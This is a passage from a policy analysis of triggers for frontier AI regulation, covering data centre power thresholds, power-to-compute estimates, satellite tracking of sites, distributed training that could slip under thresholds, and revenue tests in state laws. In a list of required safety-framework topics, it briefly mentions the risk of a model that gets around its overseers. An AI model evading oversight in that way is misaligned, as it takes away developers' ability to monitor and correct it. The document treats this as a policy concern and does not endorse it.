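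The Colorado bill addresses splitting by adding up the peak loads of several new data centres. They would be covered if their collective peak load exceeded 60 MW, even if none exceeded 30 MW alone. Two 29 MW sites, totalling 58 MW, would still fall below both thresholds.

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill

One bill in the U.S. Congress connects megawatts with AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Sanders announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

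The definition of an AI data centre covers all the buildings and stationary equipment on a single site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", if one entity or a group of companies under common control owns or operates them. A building with many tenants counts the same as one with a single occupant.

The facility must then pass one of two tests. It passes the first if someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", with no minimum power. The second applies whether or not the site runs any AI. The site must have a maximum rated capacity or total peak load above 20 MW, and it must either be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling that reaches individual components. Dense racks and liquid cooling serve as signs of AI hardware. Because the bill accepts either rated capacity or peak load, the half-empty site in the earlier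 example would meet the 20 MW threshold with its 30 MW rating.

| Facility | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MW site that trains AI models | Perhaps | Only if this is "at scale", which the bill does not define |
| 25 MW site for weather simulation, liquid-cooled, no AI | Yes | Power and cooling are enough |
| 25 MW site for web hosting, air-cooled, 10 kW racks, no AI | No | Fails both tests |
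| Two adjoining 12 MW buildings of sister companies, liquid-cooled | Yes | Common control brings the total to 24 MW |
| The same two buildings 100 miles apart, no AI | Probably not | Separate sites, unless a data link makes them "connected" |

The last case depends on the words "otherwise connected". They follow "contiguous" and "adjacent", so they most naturally refer to a physical link such as a shared road or power line. If a fibre-optic cable were enough, most of a large company's data centres could count as one site.

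The common-control rule makes it hard to divide a campus among subsidiaries, but it does less to limit renting. A developer could rent space in five unrelated buildings of 15 MW each. If their owners ran the buildings, none of the five would meet the power test, so the test of use "at scale" would have to cover them.

The moratorium would end only when Congress had expressly ended it and passed one or more laws meeting a long list of conditions. The safety condition would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Other conditions concern jobs, the sharing of AI wealth, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labour, so a law that only set up model review would not end the moratorium.

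The size of a data centre would therefore decide which building work has to stop, but not which models need approval, because the condition on review covers AI products generally and has no power threshold. During the halt, companies could keep using their existing data centres. The owner of the 100,000-chip cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about every 29 days, and the bill would add no duty to test the results. The halt would burden companies that want to expand, which gives them a reason to support the laws Sanders wants.

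A halt could still slow progress if developers need larger clusters for more dangerous models. The ban on "upgrading" might prevent a company from replacing old chips with faster ones in the same building, although the bill does not define the word. The halt would not affect a model trained with less compute on existing machines.

The bill also requires the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering matters such as water, energy, noise, wages and financing. The required topics do not include AI models. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill contains no fines.

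Some Democratic senators oppose the bill. The Latin Times reports that Mark Warner called a moratorium "idiocy" and said it would only mean that China moved faster. John Fetterman made a similar objection. The bill partly addresses this objection by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for AI "at scale", to countries without comparable laws. That would limit foreign competitors that depend on American hardware but not those that make their own. The bill's definition of an AI data centre applies only to the section on construction, so the term is undefined in the section on exports.

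### Senator Warner's framework

*A Framework for America's AI Future*, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July 2026, contains separate bills for data centres and for model testing, each with its own trigger.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would require disclosures from data centres with a "power demand" of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI. Data centres that the federal government owns and operates for its own use would be exempt. Operators would submit estimates at least 180 days before opening and a report every year afterwards. The reports would include monthly water and electricity use, peak demand in megawatts, greenhouse gas emissions and backup generators. Federal agencies would publish them, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to withhold the information.

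Like the GRID Act, the bill leaves "power demand" undefined. A site that has not opened has no load to measure, so its operator would have to apply the test to the site's rated capacity or to a forecast. An operator that negligently failed to report would face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day, rising to $100,000 for a knowing failure or a false report. Warner's summary says the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would impose fines, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not name a federal enforcer.

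The same bill includes a tax rule with a different test and no minimum size. Owners of an "AI data center" would lose bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of the cost of new equipment in the first year, unless the building had a high green-building rating. The term covers a data centre with at least one graphics processor if at least 20% of the facility is "used for developing or operating" AI. King & Spalding note that the bill does not specify how to calculate the 20%. If AI took up 10% of a building's floor space and used 40% of its electricity, the owner and the tax authority could disagree about whether the rule applied.

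Warner's Secure AI Development Act addresses model safety, which the data centre bill does not, and would apply regardless of a data centre's size. It would require developers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding, it defines these models by their ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks, with no fixed compute threshold. It would therefore cover a dangerous model from a 5 MW data centre. Under the data centre bill, a 500 MW site would have to report its water and electricity use even if it ran only harmless models. In late July, the firm thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

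## What a data centre's power reveals about the models inside

A data centre's power limits how much computation its chips can do in a given time. Someone who knows a site's megawatts can therefore estimate how quickly a developer could train a model there that passes a legal compute threshold. The estimate also depends on the type of chip, and it doesn't show whether anyone is training a model at the site.

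### From megawatts to training compute

The conversion starts with the number of chips the site can power:

chips = site power ÷ site power per chip

The hardware formula described earlier then turns the number of chips into training compute.

A site needs more power per chip than the chip's own rating because it also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's guide to sizing data centres, adds 14% to the servers' power for other computing equipment. It then multiplies the total by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most other operators, to cover cooling and electrical losses. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 watts, and 1,400 watts is a fairly low round figure for its full share of a site's power.

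At 20 MW, the threshold in both the GRID Act and the moratorium bill, the calculation runs as follows:

20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 chips

14,300 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% ≈ 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP ÷ (5.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.75 million seconds ≈ 20 days.

Reaching 10^26 operations takes ten times as long, about 200 days. If a law counted only the power of the computing equipment, as the EU's energy rules do, a site at the same 20 MW threshold could hold up to 40% more chips and would finish sooner.

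Newer chips shorten these times. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. A 20 MW site would have one five-hundredth of that speed. The table keeps utilisation at 40%.

| Chip and number format | Chips in 20 MW | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
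|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 14,300 | 20 days | 200 days |
| H100, 8-bit | 14,300 | 10 days | 100 days |
| GB200, 8-bit | 7,400 | 7 days | 72 days |

At 8 bits, switching to the newer chip cuts the time by almost 30%. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use the 8-bit format.

The records for the largest sites suggest a similar rate of improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt doubles about every 23 months. If that continued, a 20 MW site built four years from now could reach 10^26 operations in under three weeks. A megawatt threshold therefore becomes less effective as chips improve, just as a compute threshold does as training methods improve.

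The improvement depends on whose chips an operator can buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that computing equipment drawing 170 MW there has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or fewer than 480 per megawatt. The GB200 cluster would match about 1,000 per megawatt, even though its power figure includes cooling. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, with Huawei's later Ascend 950 chips, to provide less computing per megawatt than the existing ones. The same megawatt threshold would therefore allow much more computing in Texas than in Inner Mongolia.

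### One building, many possible uses

A site can draw the same power whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres to switch between uses, and *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among those uses. Even if a site only trains models, its power does not show how many it trains. Over 200 days the 20 MW site could train one model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, which all three state laws would cover, or ten models with 10^25 each, which none of the laws would cover.

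Meter readings might help show whether a data centre is training a model. Epoch AI notes that the electrical load is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates far more when a site is serving users or running experiments. A utility that saw a flat load for three months could suspect a long training run. But a busy site can train models and do other work at the same time, and a factory can have a flat load too.

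Power also does not identify the company behind a model. In a list of record-holding sites, Epoch AI names SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the group's ownership figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so using them to rank AI developers would badly underestimate those that rent.

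Suppose a law required anyone who owned or operated a site above 20 MW to assess the catastrophic risks of the models inside. It would cover a landlord who rents a quarter of a 60 MW building to an AI developer and the rest to a bank and a film studio, even though the landlord trains no models. The landlord could report the building's electricity use accurately, but to assess the developer's model, the landlord would need test results and training records that the developer has strong reason to keep secret. The problem would be worse at Colossus 1, where the landlord also develops AI models and would be asking a competitor for that information.

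Suppose the developer rents 15 MW in each of four such buildings and owns none of them. Its combined 60 MW is enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 67 days with H100s running at 16-bit speeds, but the law imposes no duty on the developer. California's law gives the more sensible result in both cases because it covers the developer from the start of the run, and not the landlord.

A facility law could work better if landlords only had to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme to learn how Chinese companies use computing power. The moratorium bill before the U.S. Senate has no such requirement, and the contents it lists for quarterly reports do not include the companies that use the chips.

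### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It estimates the computing power from the cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

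Air quality permits can help estimate a data centre's power. Operators normally need one for their diesel backup generators, and the application states how many generators there will be and how large they are. Many operators install enough backup for the whole site, although Epoch AI finds that this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Requests to connect to the grid can come even earlier than permit applications. In the US, requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process.

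Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, which removes one source of evidence. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators at undisclosed locations. He also mentions an unresolved lawsuit over turbines that xAI allegedly ran without permits.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true computing power. For one building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates of total power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, it first misidentified the cooling equipment and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Estimating power from cooling equipment does not work for the standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans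 outside, though such a building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW may be missing, and a regulator enforcing a 20 MW threshold would need to find those between 20 and 100 MW.

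Other analysts also disagree with Epoch AI about large sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's guide to the biggest campuses, reports that Epoch AI expects Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

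These uncertainties multiply when an outsider converts power into training compute. If the estimate is 20 MW, the true figure could easily be between 14 and 28 MW. The chips might be H100s working at 16 bits or GB200s working at 8, and utilisation might be between 20% and 60%. A 100-day run could then have used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^26 operations, a sixteenfold range that includes the American threshold.

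### Horinger and Colossus 2

In a comparison published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The profile of Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a site even when its country publishes little about it. Researchers dated the start of land clearing to October 2023. They judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because it was structurally complete and the fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the image, a sign that they were turning. Another building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they waited two months before counting it as operational. They left out one zone of the campus because it lacked the cooling that AI work needs.

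The chips inside are less certain. Epoch AI infers from the company's disclosures and from what was available at the time that they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

At 40% utilisation, Horinger's estimated 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about 18 days, and Colossus 2 would take just over one day. Although Horinger is much smaller, either site could therefore cross a 10^26 threshold quickly. The images cannot show whether either company has used its site for such a run.

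### Staying below the line

An operator can avoid a 20 MW threshold by building at 19 MW. With GB200 chips, a developer needs only about 15 MW to train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days, so it could stay below the threshold without dividing the work between sites. Two 15 MW sites working together would finish in about 50 days.

Large companies already link sites. Microsoft has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta that are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". A rule that counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre would still count these two sites separately. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network links them.

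Splitting a training run across distant sites would add little to its duration or cost. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site would process part of a batch of data, and then all the sites would exchange updates to the model. A batch would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allowed at most a quarter of a second for each exchange, so the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Signals would cross the whole network in only 24 milliseconds. Sending the updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take most of the remaining time, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

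Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, every location needs its own permits, and a future training method might need faster communication than distant sites can provide. Companies would spread out mainly because electricity is short in any one place. Each of the 23 sites would have at least 300 MW, far above any threshold in the energy laws, so a 20 MW rule would still cover companies that link sites for this reason.

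### Training over slow connections

Epoch AI's hypothetical network needs expensive dedicated cables, but other training methods need less communication. In conventional training, all the chips exchange updates after every batch, and one slow chip can delay the rest. With a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps before merging their changes. In a newer version from Google DeepMind, a central program merges whichever copies are ready, so no group has to wait for the others.

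*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. The Commerce Department's proposed cluster rule would have counted two buildings as one cluster only if the link between them exceeded 300 gigabits per second, at least 60 times the speed DeepMind used.

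The method can also combine different generations of chips, which helps anyone with scattered hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used two generations of Google's chips. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, but the run matched the results of one in which every group waited for the others. The largest model in the paper's direct comparisons had only 9 billion parameters, however. Another test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26. Nobody has published a test of the method near that threshold.

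*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper on governance, distinguishes large companies that train across several clusters from community projects that train over the internet with no central point of control. The table lists three community-style runs. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use the formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency |
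|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a conventional H100 cluster's |

The first two efficiency figures measure only how long the chips spent waiting for the network, not how much the model learned from each operation. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare their model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model of about the same size. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%), but lower on several tests of common sense. LLaMA-2-70B had nearly twice as much training data, but it is an old model, far behind the current frontier.

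Up to 20 participants at a time helped train Covenant-72B, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At the GB200's 2.7 kW of site power per chip, a participant with eight chips would draw about 22 kW, and 20 such participants would draw about 430 kW. Even in one building, they would have been below the EU's 500 kW reporting threshold. The training run used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

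*Agora*, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), describes the Pluralis-8B run, in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left over 40 days. Each held only part of the model, and the system is designed to prevent any single party from ever having all the weights. That would make it difficult to say who had "trained" a model under the state laws. In this case, a regulator could at least have questioned the company Pluralis, which ran the service that admitted contributors.

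Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs at the time had used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI considers the technical obstacles surmountable but doubts that these projects will assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. It bases its estimate of what volunteers can manage on the peak speed of Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on people's home computers. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU threshold but not the American one.

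Spreading a run over more participants also wastes compute. Epoch AI cites results in which training with DiLoCo on eight nodes performed as well as a conventional run using two-thirds as much compute, and it extrapolates to a sixfold loss with 10,000 nodes. DeepMind's 2026 results with eight groups show little or no loss, so the loss may be smaller with newer methods. A developer that only wanted to avoid a megawatt threshold would need far fewer than 10,000 sites.

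### Building abroad

A facility law applies only to buildings in its own territory, but a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. If one country put costly safety duties on large data centres, developers could rent capacity elsewhere. Governments already influence where companies put their chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, which gives them a reason to train abroad.

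The EU avoids much of this problem by regulating models placed on its market, wherever the developer trained them. Harned points out that a company could still train a large model, never offer it in Europe, and sell Europeans a smaller model distilled from it with less than 10^25 operations. The smaller model would escape the obligations triggered at that threshold unless the Commission designated it.

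### Which drafting answers which gap

| Way around a site threshold | Possible drafting answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several small sites with one owner | Add up all sites under common control, whatever the distance or network speed | Space in other companies' buildings |
| Renting space | Make landlords and cloud companies identify large customers, and put model duties on the customer | Customers that use front companies |
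| More efficient chips in the same building | Set the threshold in operations per second | Disputes over number formats |
| One training run over many sites | Count all the operations used to train the model | Outsiders cannot easily check the total |
| Volunteers training over the internet | Put the duty on whoever organises the run or releases the model | Runs without a clear organiser |
| Building abroad | Cover any model offered in the jurisdiction | Models that the developer keeps for its own use |

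Adding up the power of sites under common control keeps the data centre as the basis of the law and is fairly easy to draft, since the moratorium bill already has a common-control rule for connected sites. But it would also cover many operators with no connection to frontier AI, because a chain of small web-hosting centres could exceed 20 MW in total. The solutions for distributed training and foreign sites replace the facility trigger with one based on the model. A legislature that adopted them would have little reason to keep megawatts as the test for safety duties.

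### A facility trigger as an early warning

Megawatts are more useful for predicting where large training runs may take place. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and Epoch AI says the largest sites take less than two years. By comparison, Erben and colleagues thought a developer has only a rough idea of its training compute three to twelve months before a run. Officials can also get evidence of construction from builders, utilities and satellites, so they do not have to rely on the developer.

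A 20 MW threshold is too low to warn officials of frontier training. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier models, so most notices from sites of that size would concern other work. A one-gigawatt threshold would produce far fewer notices. With GB200 chips at 30% utilisation, a gigawatt site could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the compute that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known when it made the calculation. Officials notified of such a site would learn that someone will soon be able to train on a new scale, while they still have time to prepare tests and hire people to run them.

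The duty should be light, in keeping with Heim and Koessler's view that cruder proxies justify less burdensome rules. An operator could report the site's location, planned power and chips, opening date and largest customers, all of which it already knows. The cluster report under Order 14110 covered much of this but left out the customers, which are the hardest part for outsiders to discover. Officials could then direct their questions about models to those customers.

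Officials could also use the reports to roughly check developers' own figures. If a company said that it had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations after renting 300 MW of GB200s for three months, officials could calculate that the chips could have performed about 20 times as many. They would then know to ask the company for an explanation, and it might have a good one, such as serving customers or running experiments.

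Such a system would give no warning of a dangerous model that took little compute to train. The 20 MW site with H100s could have trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with strong hacking skills, in less than four weeks, based on the earlier estimate of the model's training compute.

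## Revenue and AI spending as triggers

The three state laws apply to developers, not data centre owners. They cover a company if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the company's revenue determines how much more it has to do.

### The $500 million test

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, including sales unrelated to AI, such as groceries.

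An early version of California's SB 53 used training compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its July 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September the figure was $500 million, and the committee listed the increase in a second analysis among changes that answered opponents' concerns. In the same round of changes, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee explained both revenue figures in terms of burden and opposition, so neither is an estimate of the revenue at which danger begins.

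Until the March 2026 amendment adopted California's test, New York's RAISE Act instead tested whether a developer had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. At the 2024 price used earlier, $100 million bought roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could meet the old test with a single run somewhat above the compute threshold, even if it never sold anything. Under the new test, a developer that has spent billions on training but has no sales doesn't count as large. A big company from another industry counts as large as soon as it begins its first frontier run.

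Legislators have also applied cost tests to individual models. As finally amended, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if the computing for its training cost at least $100 million. This was meant to keep the law from covering ever more models as computing got cheaper, but it could also exempt models that are just as dangerous as those covered earlier. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is no longer covered. Cost is also easier to dispute than a count of operations, because a developer that owns its chips can report a lower figure than one that rents them at market prices.

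### What only large developers owe

The revenue test matters because most of the demanding duties depend on it. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Besides the capability thresholds and safeguards described earlier, the framework must cover:

- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the use of outside evaluators;
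- the response to safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, usually every three months. The developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

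New York and Illinois also require companies to keep ownership and business information on file with a state agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois requires independent audits as well.

A developer below $500 million has none of these duties, even for a powerful model that it uses only internally.

### The argument for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for a trigger based on the developer. It argues that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover large AI companies, rather than particular models or uses.

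The first is that many risks arise from a company's activities as a whole. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Assessing models separately could also miss dangers that arise when they are used together. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable AI agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. A rule about the company's practices could cover all these cases.

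This premise is convincing, and the state laws already reflect it by requiring a large developer's framework to cover governance, security and internal use. But it concerns what the duties should be and doesn't settle which companies should have them.

The second premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once because its properties stay the same after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself, because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. They also expect legislators to find it easier to track companies' spending than training methods.

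The third premise is that frontier development is expensive and only a few companies do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A high financial threshold would cover these companies, exempt start-ups, and let regulators with few technical staff concentrate on the developers that matter most. It would also put the costs on companies that can afford them.

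This is the weakest premise, because it holds only while dangerous abilities remain expensive. The strong hacking skills of DeepSeek's V4-Pro suggest that some are already becoming cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if such abilities spread widely, but argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

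A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. The law would then not need to define a new model, though those capabilities would still be difficult to detect.

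Even if all four premises hold, they do not support a revenue test specifically. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This trigger measures how much a company invests in AI, and including plans covers a company before it has spent the money. Revenue from an unrelated business, such as selling groceries, shows neither current nor planned investment in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss laws that combine a compute trigger with duties on the whole company, much as the state laws do. They call this a sensible intermediate step that keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

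### What revenue measures

Revenue has some advantages as a trigger. Companies already record it for their accounts and taxes, auditors know how to check it, and regulators can interpret it without any knowledge of machine learning. A company also has little reason to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework.

The main objection to revenue triggers is that sales are not evidence of capability. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the California law passed, observes that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. The essay is sceptical of the whole law, but this point is valid even if one supports the law. The essay also warns that size thresholds can discourage companies from growing past them, as critics say of French rules that begin at 50 employees.

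The essay's objection about companies outside the AI industry is less serious. It cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Almost none of them will train a model with 10^26 operations, and revenue alone does not trigger any obligations. As the essay acknowledges, a large company can stay outside the law by licensing and customising someone else's model, which most would do anyway because it is cheaper.

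The revenue test is easier to defend as a measure of ability to pay, but it measures that imperfectly too, because it ignores costs and capital. A laboratory with $5 billion of investors' money in the bank and no customers could easily afford an audit.

### Four developers

Four hypothetical developers show where the test goes wrong. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so each is subject to the basic duties.

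**A laboratory without sales** has spent $2 billion a year on AI for three years. Because it has no revenue, it does not count as large in any of the three states, and their laws would not require it to tell the public or the state how it manages catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute's post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls a similar gap in a federal draft the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, a founder of Safe Superintelligence, which the post says was worth $32 billion.

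A supermarket group has $40 billion in annual sales and spends $100 million a year on AI. In one year, $70 million of that went to a single frontier model. The group counts as large under the state laws, so it needs the full framework. This is burdensome for a small AI team but hardly unfair, since the group can afford it and its model may be as dangerous as anyone else's. If the AI team were an independent company with the same model and few customers, it would have only the basic duties.

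**A public research institute** run as a non-profit might receive $600 million a year from a government, earn $5 million from sales and spend $500 million on AI. It exceeds the revenue threshold if "annual gross revenues" includes grants, but is far below it if the term means only sales. Government payments for services also add to a developer's revenue, while government purchases of its shares normally don't. If the government controls both the developer and an oil company, a regulator could argue that the two are affiliates under common control, though a court might be reluctant to treat a whole state as a corporate group.

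**A fast-growing start-up** spends $1.2 billion on AI in 2026 and makes its first sales in January 2027, taking in $100 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in June, but California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the start-up doesn't count as large until January 1, 2028. It could release several frontier models before then without publishing a framework. Similarly, a large company whose annual sales drop to $490 million stays in that category until the next January, then leaves it even if its models have become more capable.

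The test's more serious errors are missing the laboratory and the start-up. Both have plenty of money and a frontier model, and the start-up may be gaining users as fast as it gains revenue.

### Affiliates and partners

An affiliate rule stops a company from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory in one subsidiary and its sales in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law has other ways to deal with sham structures. Courts can hold owners responsible when they abuse a company's separate legal existence ("piercing the corporate veil"), and labour law can treat linked companies as one employer. They expect evasion attempts to be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

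Those doctrines are less useful for genuine partnerships. Suppose a laboratory has $80 million in sales, and a cloud company with $200 billion in sales owns 40% of it and supplies all its chips. If the 40% stake does not give the cloud company control, the two are not affiliates and the laboratory is not large. The laboratory would become large as soon as the cloud company bought enough shares to take control, even though its models had not changed. A joint venture with five equal owners may have no controlling owner, and its only revenue may be what the owners pay to cover its costs.

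A large company can also have another firm do the training. *More on SB 53* warns that size thresholds favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to small, exempt firms. A bank could pay an independent start-up $90 million to train a frontier model for it. The start-up would not count as large, and the bank would not be a frontier developer because it did not train the model.

The affiliate rule can also be too broad. If an investment firm controls both a hotel chain with $2 billion in sales and a small AI laboratory, the hotels' revenue makes the laboratory a large frontier developer.

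#### Gross revenue and partners' shares

Many developers sell through other companies' platforms. Suppose customers pay $600 million for access to a model through a cloud partner, which keeps 20% and passes on $480 million to the developer. The developer exceeds the threshold if it counts the full $600 million, but not if it counts only the $480 million it receives.

The word "gross" doesn't settle which company made the sale, though it seems to suggest the larger figure. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company records the full price as revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that only arranges someone else's sale records its fee. Two developers with the same customers and income could therefore report different revenues because their contracts differ. A statute could avoid this by counting all payments by final customers for the developer's models,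 whoever collects them.

Sales within a corporate group could be counted twice. If a laboratory sells $300 million of services to its parent, which resells them to customers for $400 million, adding the two companies' revenues gives $700 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, would show $400 million. The state laws refer to the revenue a developer and its affiliates "collectively" had, which could support either method.

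### The FRONTIER Act's two conditions

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add AI spending to the test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It has not become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, all of which require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two higher tiers also depend on what a developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the preceding 36 months.

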